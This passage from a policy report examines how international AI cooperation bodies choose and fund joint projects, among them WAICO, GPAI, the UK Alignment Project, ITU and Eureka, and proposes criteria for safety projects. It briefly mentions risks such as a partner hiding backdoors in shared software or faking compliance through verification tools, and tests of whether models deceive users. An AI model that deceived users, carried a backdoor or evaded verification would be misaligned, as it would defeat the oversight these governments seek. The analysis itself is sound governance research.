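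It is unclear how much anyone has used either platform since then. A repository is easy to open but tedious to maintain, because someone has to check the entries, remove outdated ones and persuade people to add more. The repository may also have to compete with the one promised in the Paris Declaration. A small institute would benefit more from one collection that experts keep up to date than from two incomplete ones.

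### The United Nations and China

Capacity-building means giving a country the people, tools and computing power to do its own work on AI. Governments that disagree about most other AI policy tend to support it. Both the United Nations and China have made it central to their diplomacy.

The UN's most visible results so far are texts and meetings. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, lists General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. He finds little regulatory substance in them and sees no prospect of a UN treaty. UN agencies do more practical work, often as partners in projects that others lead, as the International Labour Organization was in New Delhi. The International Telecommunication Union runs its own programme, AI for Good.

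Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. GPAI is six years older but is not based on a treaty.

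SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, describes WAICO as a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. Most of WAICO's members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the United States and the EU's member states have not joined. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network, so at least one government sees no conflict between them.

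WAICO is not itself a joint project, since its members take on legal duties such as paying annual dues. It is meant to run joint projects, though. SESEC lists three priorities:

- building capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research;
- matching countries that need AI applications with those that can supply them;
- supporting the UN's work on AI.

Safety appears among the purposes in the founding agreement, which include addressing AI's risks together, but not among these priorities.

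WAICO's financing is unusual. Members will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and WAICO may also accept money from companies and individuals if its council approves. Magliveras notes that it may also earn revenue from "cooperative projects", which he takes to mean that it could sell services to members and outsiders. An organisation that earns money by matching buyers with suppliers has a reason to arrange many deals. It is unclear whether it would also warn a buyer about an unsafe product, especially if the supplier is Chinese, like the host government. SESEC raises a related concern that members with little technology of their own may end up adopting Chinese standards.

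WAICO is not yet running, and its agreement takes effect only after three ratifications. China was the first country to ratify, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua on 9 November in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. A foreign ministry spokesman said then that China would work to get the organisation running. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but Magliveras warns that it could start with very few members. With three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting and take decisions.

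The July conference in Shanghai also produced an action plan on AI cooperation and development. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026), companies and officials signed 32 AI projects there with a total investment of more than 40.9 billion yuan, or nearly $6 billion. These are investments in Shanghai, so none of the money should count towards capacity-building abroad.

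### Safety, development and changes of government

Leaving aside the declarations and the UN's forums, the survey yields seven initiatives.

| Initiative | Main aim | Depends mainly on | Furthest point reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US research | Research | Two governments | EU tenders for its own side |
| Current AI | Access | France, foundations, companies | First grants, a device and a prototype chatbot |
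| ROOST | Safety | Technology companies | Tools in daily use on several platforms |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Development | Volunteer governments | Announced; use unclear |
| Trusted AI Commons | Safety | Volunteer governments | Framework written; use unclear |
| Equitable AI Transitions Playbook | Development | India and a UN agency | Guide produced |
| WAICO | Capacity-building | China and members' dues | Agreement signed; China has ratified |

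Two of the seven initiatives are mainly about safety. The count depends a little on how they are classified, since Current AI funds some auditing tools and WAICO's agreement mentions risk, but safety initiatives are a minority under any reasonable classification. Neither of the two tests the most advanced models. Governments have left that testing mostly to the Network, while research money comes from funds such as the Alignment Project.

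Projects on access to AI probably attract more members than projects on testing because a language dataset or a training course is useful to almost any country, and a country loses nothing when its neighbour gets one too. Testing an advanced model requires scarce specialists and often the developer's cooperation, and the results may embarrass a company that a government wants to protect. Even successful access projects would be weak evidence about whether working together leads countries to test AI in the same way, because most of them don't aim for that.

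Of these initiatives, only the EU-US research has clearly been through a government changing its mind, and only part of it survived. The European tenders went ahead because the Commission had its own budget and its own reasons to want better cancer imaging. The joint part relied on a council of ministers and faded when one side stopped attending.

Current AI depends less on any single government, since France supplied only about a quarter of its funding commitments. ROOST depends more on its corporate donors than on any government, and if the donors withdrew, platforms could keep running the software they had already installed. The Indian platforms look more fragile because each AI summit has a new host with its own priorities, and Switzerland, the next host, has no obligation to support India's projects. WAICO's members must give a year's notice before leaving, which protects it against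 sudden departures by small members but would do little if Beijing lost interest.

The new Trump administration let the TTC lapse but kept the American testing institute in the Network. The institute had its own staff and could join a test without waiting for ministers to meet. The Institut Montaigne drew a similar lesson from the TTC's failure, recommending that Europe replace overloaded political formats with steady technical exchanges between regulators and agencies. Two cases are too few to prove that technical cooperation survives political change better than ministerial cooperation does, and the Trump administration may have cared more about testing AI than about working with Europe on weather forecasting.

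## How does the Global Partnership on AI choose its projects?

GPAI changed how it chooses projects when it merged with the OECD in 2024. Under the terms of reference of November 2022, experts and governments drew up a joint programme, and the experts made the final decision on what they published. Since the merger, governments have decided the main programme by consensus. Experts can pursue other ideas as associated projects, outside the programme and its budget. One project, Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), started under the old rules and finished under the new ones.

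### From an idea to an approved project

SAFE began with a request from American representatives. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they asked Inma Martinez, who chaired GPAI's expert group, for a quick analysis of the problems that generative AI would make worse. According to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), Martinez called together the support centres and the working-group chairs in January 2023 and held a town hall for experts and governments on 15 May, which led to the proposal for SAFE. The project was to map who was working on AI safety, assess their methods and present solutions to governments. G7 leaders also wanted practical projects on generative AI, and in October 2023 they told ministers to include "project based cooperation" with GPAI and the OECD in their plans (G7, 2023).

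Under GPAI's 2022 terms, a project was supposed to start from a theme. The experts proposed themes for the following year. The country next in line to chair GPAI then drafted a list in consultation with the current and previous chairs. Officials from every member government, meeting as the Executive Council, settled the final version, and ministers approved it at their annual meeting. Both groups voted only if a member objected, and a vote required a two-thirds majority.

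The chair could shape this list considerably. For 2023, GPAI's experts proposed four themes: the UN's development goals, participation by affected communities, steering new technology towards the public interest, and wider access to AI's economic benefits. Japan, the incoming chair, wanted a "resilient society" theme, and ministers supported it in their Tokyo declaration (GPAI, 2022). Ministers added sustainable agriculture in the *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (GPAI, 2023), agreed at a summit in New Delhi.

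The themes probably excluded very little. The experts put SAFE, projects on AI for farms and projects on AI literacy for factory workers under one theme, "resilient society". Ministerial themes did not guarantee interest either. Climate change was a priority in 2023, but the organisers of a Montreal workshop that September cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested.

Once the themes were fixed, four working groups of experts proposed projects by a two-thirds vote. The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. SAFE did not fit this stage well, because it spanned all four groups and came from the expert body as a whole. The terms describe no separate route for such a project.

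The proposals then went to the Steering Committee, which turned them into a work plan. Six of its members represented governments and six represented the experts. Governments had gained a seat in the 2022 revision; GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) lists five seats for them and six for the other members. Decisions needed a two-thirds majority, or eight of the twelve votes, so neither side could approve a project alone. The committee could change a proposal, but only after consulting the working group.

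The rules made Martinez, as head of the expert group, a co-chair of this committee. Martinez later became one of SAFE's two leaders. In the annual report, Martinez writes that a direct relationship with one member government allowed the experts to react to ChatGPT. An expert without such a contact would presumably have had to wait for the yearly cycle.

The Executive Council had to approve the plan as a whole. The plan for 2024 contained 25 projects, 12 of them new, with SAFE listed first. GPAI had 29 members by then, so ten governments voting together could have blocked the plan.

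SAFE was approved before it had a team. GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *SAFE Project* reports that the project was approved in December 2023 and its leaders were appointed between July and September 2024, after Japan had set up the Tokyo centre with SAFE as its core task. The centre invited about 400 experts to apply and chose 18, who held their first full meeting in October 2024.

### Who could block what

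Most decisions under the 2022 terms needed a large minority to stop them. In three cases one objector was enough.

| Decision | Who made it | What it took to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Themes for the year | Ministers | More than a third of members |
| Project proposal | Working group | More than a third of its experts |
| Draft work plan | Steering Committee | Five of twelve votes |
| Final work plan | Executive Council | More than a third of members |
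| Working with people or bodies outside the expert group | Project leads | One lead |
| Significant outside contribution through a support centre | The centre, after notifying governments | One member government |
| Finished product | Project leads | One lead |

Each project needed at least three leads, and all of them had to approve the product, so one cautious lead could hold up the others. Governments could comment on drafts but not veto the final text. They protected themselves with disclaimers, which had to make clear whose views a publication expressed. This gave experts room to write something that a government disliked.

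If a support centre planned a collaboration that would bring in outside money or other significant help, it had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance. If any member objected, the collaboration could not go ahead. The terms do not define "significant" or require the objector to give reasons.

Such a strict rule makes some sense, because a company that pays for a project may gain influence over work that carries the name of dozens of governments. But it could also block harmless help. The European Law Institute's *GPAI Project on Co-generated Data*, for example, describes the institute's contribution in late 2024 to a project on data that several parties create together. Under the 2022 terms, one government could have blocked such a contribution if it was significant and came through a centre, but would have needed nine allies to block the work plan that contained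 the project.

SAFE did not follow the rules on products exactly. Its report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), lists two co-leads, one fewer than the 2022 terms require, perhaps because they were appointed after the merger. According to a note at the front, members did not approve the report because GPAI had planned it before the merger. Governments had therefore agreed to the project without endorsing what it produced, much as the old rules intended.

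### Who paid

GPAI's funding had three parts under the 2022 terms. Members were expected to fund the secretariat in equal shares, which came to €54,000 each by 2024. Canada, France and later Japan paid for their own support centres. Contributions to projects were voluntary, and members could either add to a common pool of seed funding or support a single project directly.

The common pool was slow to appear. Ministers meeting in Tokyo in November 2022 still called it "proposed". Eleven months later Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, told the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting, that France and Canada had historically provided the basic project money and that a fund open to all members was coming (IGF, 2023). The experts' annual report, published soon afterwards, still described the two countries as the source of the basic budget.

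A proposal could therefore pass every vote and still lack funding. The Montreal workshop produced 44 ideas, and five entered the 2024 plan as future projects that needed more money than the basic budget could cover. The experts invited governments to adopt these projects and offered faster approval to any government that did.

One of those five would have audited how AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct. It would have come closer to a shared safety practice than most of the plan, because auditors in several countries could have reused its method. But it could start only if it found a sponsor. When experts have more ideas than money, the governments willing to pay do much of the selecting, whatever the voting rules are.

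### The criteria

The 2022 terms set some broad criteria for projects. A project had to match the members' priorities and concern the application of AI, and it could not deal with national defence. It was meant to be useful in different countries and to help governments make policy. The OECD could send someone to each working group to make sure the experts did not repeat the OECD's work.

These criteria can rule out an unsuitable project but are little help in choosing between two suitable ones. The terms contain no scoring system and no limit on cost. They do not require a team to name an organisation that wants the product or to explain how to tell whether it worked. They also contain no rule for when a project should end, although 13 of the 25 projects in the 2024 plan continued from the year before.

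More detailed criteria may have existed. The terms required the Steering Committee to develop guidance for working groups on preparing proposals, in consultation with the Executive Council. GPAI does not appear to have published any such guidance, so even if the committee wrote it, outsiders could not check whether the chosen projects met it.

In their 2022 report, the experts did propose specific criteria, but for judging entries to a prize contest for responsible AI. The seven sample criteria included a partnership between richer and poorer countries, a commitment to share data openly, and the potential to affect the stated goal within 15 to 20 months. Such criteria would have been just as useful for GPAI's own projects.

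### The procedure since the merger

The new procedure comes from a concept note that GPAI (2024) sent to ministers on 26 June 2024. The ministers had two days to comment, and silence counted as approval, though officials had been discussing the plan since March.

The Plenary of all members, which meets twice a year, now decides the main work programme and its budget by consensus. A Steering Group meets roughly once a month to prepare these decisions but cannot make them itself. It includes interested governments, the support centres, the working-group chairs, and representatives of business, unions, civil society and the technical community. All of them can propose projects, but only the governments have a vote in the Plenary.

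For a report in the main programme, OECD staff draft an outline with the relevant experts and take it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. They then write the full text, again in consultation with the experts. The Plenary must approve the report before it is published and carries the GPAI and OECD logos.

Consensus gives every government a veto over both a project and its product. With GPAI's present membership, the old two-thirds rule would have required sixteen objectors to block a decision. In practice, governments often let through proposals they mildly dislike, and officials can usually reword a text to satisfy an unhappy member, though the easiest way to do so is to make it vaguer.

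The secretariat now depends mainly on the OECD's core budget for AI. Members that do not already contribute to that budget pay €20,000 a year, much less than the equal share members used to pay.

Associated projects follow a much simpler procedure, set out in a single-page annex to the note, which calls them "affiliated". A team that wants the label informs the member governments through the secretariat, and the governments have three weeks to comment on the proposal and the use of the brand. The annex does not specify what happens if a government objects. The project gets nothing from the common budget, and its logo must show both that it is linked to GPAI and that it is separate from the official programme.

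OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* says that the centres are supporting nine associated projects in 2026 and describes seven of them:

| Associated project | Main work |
|---|---|
| Scaling Responsible AI Solutions | Mentoring for teams that develop AI |
| Government Data Sharing Roadmap | Tools and workshops for public bodies |
| VIADUCT | Reports on sharing data to train AI |
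| AI@Work Labs Network | Joint research on AI and employment |
| Student communities | Challenges, field research and online discussions |
| Multilingual and multicultural AI | Datasets and models for more languages and cultures |
| Living labs for impact | An open platform for testing and sharing good practice |

At least two of the seven projects predate the merger. GPAI started the student project in 2021, and Scaling Responsible AI Solutions was in the 2024 work plan. The last two in the table are new and came from a workshop in Tokyo in May 2025. The OECD's *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop* reports that more than 170 people took part, working in 12 groups that each designed projects. It does not explain how the centres chose between the groups' ideas.

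None of the seven is a joint test of advanced AI models. The main programme contains somewhat more on safety. When ministers met in New Delhi in February 2026, the priorities included a better system for companies to report how they follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, and analysis of AI agents (GPAI, 2026). Much of the rest was information gathering, such as tracking national policies and collecting data on computing power. Piloting and mentoring, the kind of applied work GPAI was founded to do, now happen mostly in the associated projects.

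### What the change gained and lost

Experts lost formal power, because they no longer hold half the seats on a decision-making committee and cannot publish a report in the main programme without government approval. The concept note also drops experts' right to nominate themselves, leaving the choice to member governments and the secretariat. In exchange, a team with its own money can start an associated project without winning a vote.

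That freedom benefits the three centres most, because they have staff and national funding. It also gives their governments some influence over which projects get done. In May 2026 the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, led a workshop in Brazil to shape the next set of associated projects. CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) says that the topics, which include AI literacy and data sovereignty, "reflect Canadian priorities", and that the centre plans to align its future work with Canada's national AI strategy. The workshop was held at the invitation of Brazil's science ministry, which may well share those priorities. Still, an expert whose idea interests none of the three funding countries would have to find money elsewhere.

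Associated projects get no common money, but the financial loss was limited because the common pool was still only a plan in late 2023, and Canada and France were paying for most of the basic work. The larger change is that other governments now only need to be told about these projects, which used to be part of a programme that at least two-thirds of the members supported or that none opposed.

Government ownership is stronger in the main programme. A ministry cannot easily dismiss a report as experts' private opinion if its own delegate approved it. But a delegate may approve a report simply because they see no harm in it. The experts had already noticed this weakness under the old rules, and their first recommendation in 2022 was that governments adopt particular projects by joining the group that steered them or by helping to put the results into practice. In 2023 ministers promised to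 adopt "relevant projects", without naming any.

SAFE shows how slow the old procedure could be. Eleven months passed between Martinez's first meeting about generative AI and the approval of the project, and ten more before the first full meeting. The experts finished by the end of 2024, after about three months, but the reports came out only in September 2025, according to GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). By then the text was out of date, since its summary says that its proposals "are set to be presented" in Paris in February 2025. The merger and the opening of a new centre caused part of the delay, so other projects may have moved faster.

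The new procedure may not be quicker. Reports in the main programme normally go at least twice to the Plenary, which may meet only twice a year, although members can also approve texts in writing between meetings. Associated projects skip those rounds, but the two that came out of the Tokyo workshop were not due to start until the following year. Finding partners and money probably accounts for much more of the wait than the three-week notice period does.

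A project can affect safety only if somebody uses its result, but neither procedure requires a team to say who will use it. The main programme has an advantage with policy reports, because the officials who approve them are also among the likely readers. Associated projects may do better with tools, because the OECD invites governments to supply real cases and try out what the teams build. A ministry that has tested a tool on its own data has a better reason to use it than one that merely raised no objection.

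A method for testing AI models would need a more specialised user, such as an AI safety institute. SAFE's report surveyed the institutes' work, but neither the 2022 terms nor the concept note gives them a role of their own in choosing or running projects. An institute can take part if its government nominates its staff as experts. Otherwise, GPAI has to persuade it to adopt a method that other people chose and developed.

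## How do other bodies choose joint projects, and by what criteria?

GPAI divided the right to propose projects between governments and experts. Other bodies mostly let one group propose them, and that group's interests influence the results. Ministers tend to pick subjects already on their agenda, as they did in the EU-US research programme. Their projects start with political support but can stall when the ministers lose interest. Sometimes a single country volunteers to lead and the rest decide whether to join. In nuclear safety research, for example, one country often offers an experiment at its own test facility and others subscribe to it. This approach means at least one government wants the result enough to pay for it, but a problem that every country shares may go without a leader because each waits for another to volunteer.

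Researchers and companies can also propose projects, either by answering a funder's open call or by designing one themselves and asking governments to back it.

### Open calls judged by experts

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, its fund for alignment research, on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million, and the fund also offered computing power.

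The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages. Applicants first sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned products and 200 on the budget. The institute judged it on five questions:

- Is the proposal relevant to the fund's research priorities?
- Is it feasible?
- Is it innovative?
- Is it actionable, with clear products and a route to the people who could use them?
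- Can the team deliver it with the money requested?

Teams that passed had four weeks to improve their proposals with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert the institute assigned to them. A panel independent of these sponsors then assessed the full applications. Each organisation paying into the fund could also score the applications by its own criteria.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About one applicant in 13 won a grant, compared with more than half of those shortlisted, so most of the selection took place in the first stage, which was based on a 1,200-word outline. The published timetable allowed one week for that stage, but it may have taken longer, since the awards came about three months later than planned.

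By February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total. The fund is international, but governments are a minority of the fifteen partners listed in the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The partners include the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, and most of the others are companies, foundations and investors, among them Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

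An open call can reach people whom no ministry would have thought to ask. One grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour and are now applying those tools to AI systems. But according to the British government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the winners were based in only eight countries, compared with 42 for the applicants. Applications from the other countries may have been weaker, but the fifth question also rewards a track record, which is hard to build in a country with little alignment research.

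Expert judgement also raises conflicts of interest in a field this small. Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, the non-profit he founded, received a grant. OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for research on the safety of products like their own and may score the proposals. The guidance keeps research sponsors off the final panel, but it sets no such rule for the board and doesn't specify how much a funder's scores count.

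The fund's future depends on its host. In February the British government announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, according to the project's website. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. The grantees work separately, so the countries' joint work is mainly funding. A good result could still become a shared safety practice, but no institute has to promise to try it.

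The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, runs an open call for AI "use cases" through its AI for Good programme. These are worked-out applications of AI to social problems such as health care or farming. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* reports that the 2025 call drew 234 submissions from 32 countries and that ITU selected 160 of them. ITU says its criteria included clarity, justification and fit with the programme's aims, and that each criterion had a fixed percentage weight.

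In December 2024, ITU set up a Technical Advisory Committee to review the submissions and advise on which ones to pilot. ITU chose 32 members from 89 nominations, based on expertise, experience of applying AI to social problems, and regional and gender balance. The members include experts from Britain, Germany and Russia, a mix that seems unlikely on a panel for testing advanced models.

ITU accepted 68 percent of submissions, a higher share than the Alignment Project, but the two calls offer different things. ITU was selecting entries for a report, and adding one more takes few resources. This favours breadth and gives small teams in poorer countries some visibility, but it puts less pressure on entrants to show that their applications work. ITU's *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact* (2024) also lists fit with the agency's own scope and standards among that year's criteria. This probably helped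 ideas close to its existing work.

### Eureka's central label and national money

Eureka is a network of ministries and funding agencies, founded in 1985, that supports research by companies and universities in more than 45 countries. Project partners choose their own topic. Eureka's *Network Projects* sets out the rules for its most flexible programme. A project must have a civilian purpose and partners from at least two countries, and no country or organisation may account for more than 70 percent of the budget. Reviewers then assess the market, the degree of innovation, the quality of the team and whether international cooperation adds anything. GPAI's 2022 terms did not state this last criterion as directly.

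A successful project receives a Eureka label but no money. Each partner applies to its own national agency, which may evaluate the project again under its own rules. One Brazilian agency warns applicants that the label does not guarantee funding, and Bulgaria has no budget for the programme.

Governments like this arrangement because they don't have to agree on a common budget or pay for projects they don't want. *Qualitative evaluation on the participation and impact on high-tech start-ups* (Van der Graaf, Snijders and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Dutch enterprise agency, found that participants valued the freedom to set their own topics, but that up to a year could pass between Eureka's decision and a national one. In a fast-moving field, others may have done the work by then. If one agency refuses funding, the other partners have to redistribute the tasks or give up.

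ITEA, the part of Eureka that deals with software, labelled 20 projects in one call, but only nine started, according to ITEA's *Calls overview*, which covers the period to the end of 2021. In a joint call on AI in 2020, about half of the projects started. WireSEAS, an AI project from the following year's call, had partners in just two countries and collapsed when one of them could not provide funding.

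ITEA now encourages teams to talk to their national authorities early, and it held 13 online country briefings before its 2025 call. ITEA's *Annual report 2025* (2026) shows 67 outlines, 38 full proposals and a record 26 labels for the 2024 call. A label marks approval, and the earlier calls show that an approved project can still be far from running.

Companies propose most of this work, so it tends to focus on things they can sell. Eureka's reviewers ask about market size and plans for commercialisation. A method for testing whether a model deceives its users would be hard to justify on those grounds, even if several governments needed it. It might score slightly better at ITEA, whose criteria also include contributions to technical standards and open-source software.

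Eurostars, Eureka's programme for small innovative companies, has the most explicit scoring system. Three experts, none of whom shares a nationality with any of the applicants, mark each application from 1 to 6 on implementation, impact and excellence. According to Eureka's *How Eurostars assesses and ranks Eurostars applications* (2026), the average on each criterion must reach 3.6, so a high mark on one criterion cannot make up for a low mark on another. In one of the document's examples, the experts give 3, 3 and 4 for implementation, three 4s for impact, and 4, 5 and 5 for excellence. The total is 36, but the application fails because its average for implementation is 3.3. An application with nine 4s would have the same total and pass.

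A panel then ranks the best applications. Eurostars automatically funds those in the top group, while those in the next group get funding only if the applicants' countries have money left.

### Which AI safety projects could rivals share?

Eureka does much of its security screening before anyone proposes a project. It says it expects member countries to have democratic governance, human rights protections and controls against the spread of weapons technology. Rival countries cannot rely on such screening, so they have to consider the risks of each project's subject.

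*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of joint safety research. The research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways, or help a rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weak points in a country's power grid, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

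The paper then considers these risks in four areas of work. The first is verification, which means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The second is protocols, which are written procedures and good practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The third is infrastructure, which covers shared computers and software. The fourth is evaluation, which covers tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

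| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help to a rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

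Protocols rate best because they mostly record what all sides already know. Verification also rates well because it can confirm a claim while revealing little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may still see how the owner guards it. A partner could also build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

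Evaluation is harder because a method for finding everything a model can do may also help a rival get more from its own models. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" makes tests more revealing, but it also improves the model's performance on many tasks. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks also requires specialists to share knowledge that governments want to keep secret. With infrastructure, the main concern is that a computer cluster bought for safety research can just as easily be used to train a dangerous model.

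The ratings are informed judgements of risk only, and Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits to later work. This omission matters for protocols. If a protocol is safe to share because everyone knows its contents, it may also change very little, which is the same objection raised against shallow agreements. Verification promises more, because each side in a race must be able to see whether the other is holding back. But the technology is immature, and Bucknall and colleagues consider formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, inadequate for language models.

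The ratings also don't show the large differences within each area. For example, testing whether a model makes false statements doesn't require state secrets, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate on such evaluations.

Most of governments' joint work on AI safety has been evaluation, which appears to go against this advice. But they have done it with partners and without China, so the joint tests cannot show whether rivals could do the same. Evaluation was also the obvious choice for institutes that exist to test models, because they had the staff for it and needed comparable results regardless of the risk ratings.

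The choice of tests fits the paper's reasoning better than the choice of area does. Three institutes began with school maths problems, which reveal nothing sensitive. The assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities involved only Britain and the United States, two very close allies. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but the number of acceptable partners plausibly shrinks as the subject becomes more sensitive.

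The United States and China were among the 30 countries behind a less risky project, an international scientific report on AI safety. Its interim version came out in May 2024. Bucknall and colleagues classify such reviews of existing research under protocols. They also mention a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

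### Five criteria for choosing a project

These procedures and the paper on rivals suggest five criteria for a joint project on AI safety:

- **Common need.** Several of the governments involved face the problem and want a solution.
- **Benefit from working jointly.** The partners can produce something together that none of them could produce as well alone. Eureka already scores this.
- **A named user.** A particular organisation has agreed to try the result. The Alignment Project asks for a route to users, which is weaker.
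- **Low risk of leakage.** The work does not spread dangerous knowledge or expose secrets to people who might misuse them.
- **A measurable result.** Someone can later tell whether the project worked. ITEA's *Selection criteria for Project Outlines and Full Project Proposals* ask for measurable technical indicators with starting and target values.

To see how the criteria work together, suppose ten institutes can afford only one of three projects. The first is a common template for reporting test results. The second tests whether AI models can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The third is a set of test questions in 20 languages that current safety tests neglect. A committee scores each project from 1 to 5 on each criterion. 5 is always the best score, so a 5 for leakage means very little risk of it.

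| Criterion | Reporting template | Pathogen test | Language test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common need | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Benefit from working jointly | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Named user | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Low risk of leakage | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Measurable result | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The pathogen test scores well on every criterion except leakage, since its questions would reveal which steps specialists consider difficult. The language set needs native speakers from many countries, so it gains a lot from joint work, but no institute has yet promised to use it. The template is useful, and all ten institutes have agreed to try it.

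| Scoring rule | Reporting template | Pathogen test | Language test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria count equally | 20 | **21** | 19 |
| Need and joint benefit count double | 27 | **31** | 28 |
| Leakage counts double | **25** | 22 | 23 |
| Equal weights, with a veto if leakage scores below 3 | **20** | Excluded | 19 |
| Need and joint benefit count double, with the same veto | 27 | Excluded | **28** |

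With equal weights, the pathogen test ranks first despite having the worst possible score for leakage. Doubling the weight on leakage moves it to last place. If the committee instead gives the most weight to need and joint benefit, the test ranks first by three points.

A veto is safer than a weight for leakage, because with a weight, enough usefulness could outweigh leakage, and nobody can take back a leaked method for making a pathogen. Weights are sensible for money or staff time, and they are still needed after the veto to choose between the template and the language set.

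Extending the veto to all five criteria, as Eurostars does with its three, would go too far here. The language set would also fail, because it has no user, but the team can fix that before the project starts. If one institute agreed to use the questions and that score rose from 2 to 5, the language set would total 22 with equal weights and beat the other two.

The leakage score also depends on who takes part. If two close allies ran the pathogen test in a secure facility, it might score 3 for leakage, which would avoid the veto and put it first with 23 points. A committee should therefore score a project together with its proposed partners, and ask whether a smaller group could do the work more safely.

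A government could abuse a veto by complaining of leakage to stop a test that would embarrass one of its own companies. Eurostars deals with national bias by excluding experts from the applicants' countries, but that would be difficult here because many of the people qualified to judge a security risk work for the governments concerned. A partial remedy is to require the objector to identify the part of the project that creates the risk, so that the team can remove it and apply again. GPAI's old rule on outside contributions did not require objectors to give the team this explanation.

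## How can the effect of a joint project be measured?

A measure of a project's effect is useful only if it would give a different result had the project changed nothing. Counts of reports, meetings and members fail this test because they can be the same whether all of a group's members adopt its method or none do.

Funding is not a much better measure. According to Chan's *Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2014), recorded funding for the voluntary partnerships launched around the UN's 2002 development summit in Johannesburg grew about fourfold in less than two years, to just over $1 billion. This was mainly because the count came to include large existing intergovernmental programmes. The organisers had hoped to attract new money, but Hale and Mauzerall, in *Thinking Globally and Acting Locally*, found that most of the funding came from governments and less than 1 percent from the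 private sector.

### What became of the Johannesburg partnerships

Governments, UN agencies, companies and charities registered about 340 partnerships with the UN, on subjects such as water, energy and farming. Many were broader than a joint project but, like joint projects, they were voluntary and set their own aims. The register was public, so researchers could study the failures as well as the successes.

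A team at VU University Amsterdam that included Chan, Philipp Pattberg and Frank Biermann built a database of the partnerships. For each one, they recorded up to three declared functions from a list of eleven, such as training or setting standards. They then searched websites and publications for fifteen types of output and checked whether these fitted the functions. For example, a partnership that promised training needed to have held a workshop, seminar or course, and one that promised new norms needed to have published a standard.

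By June 2008, only 37.6 percent of the partnerships had outputs that fully matched their functions, while 19.1 percent had a partial match and 43.3 percent had none. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, divide the sample differently. They report that about 38 percent had little or no measurable output, and that 42 percent of those with some output were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. In total, 211 partnerships, or roughly three in five, fell into one of these two groups.

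These results are worse than they look because the test was lenient. Workshops counted towards seven of the eleven functions, and the test required no evidence that participants used what they learned. Chan therefore treats a full match as a minimal indicator. The Network's guide to automated evaluation would probably have passed as soon as it was finished, even if nobody had used it.

The test could also wrongly fail a partnership that did its work but published little about it. But this probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since only 15 percent of the partnerships reported a budget plan and about 30 percent appeared to have staff.

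Pattberg and Widerberg also reviewed the research on why some partnerships do better, discussed it with large civil society organisations, and arrived at nine conditions for success:

- a suitable mix of partners, including the powerful ones
- effective leadership
- precise goals, ideally clear and measurable from the outset
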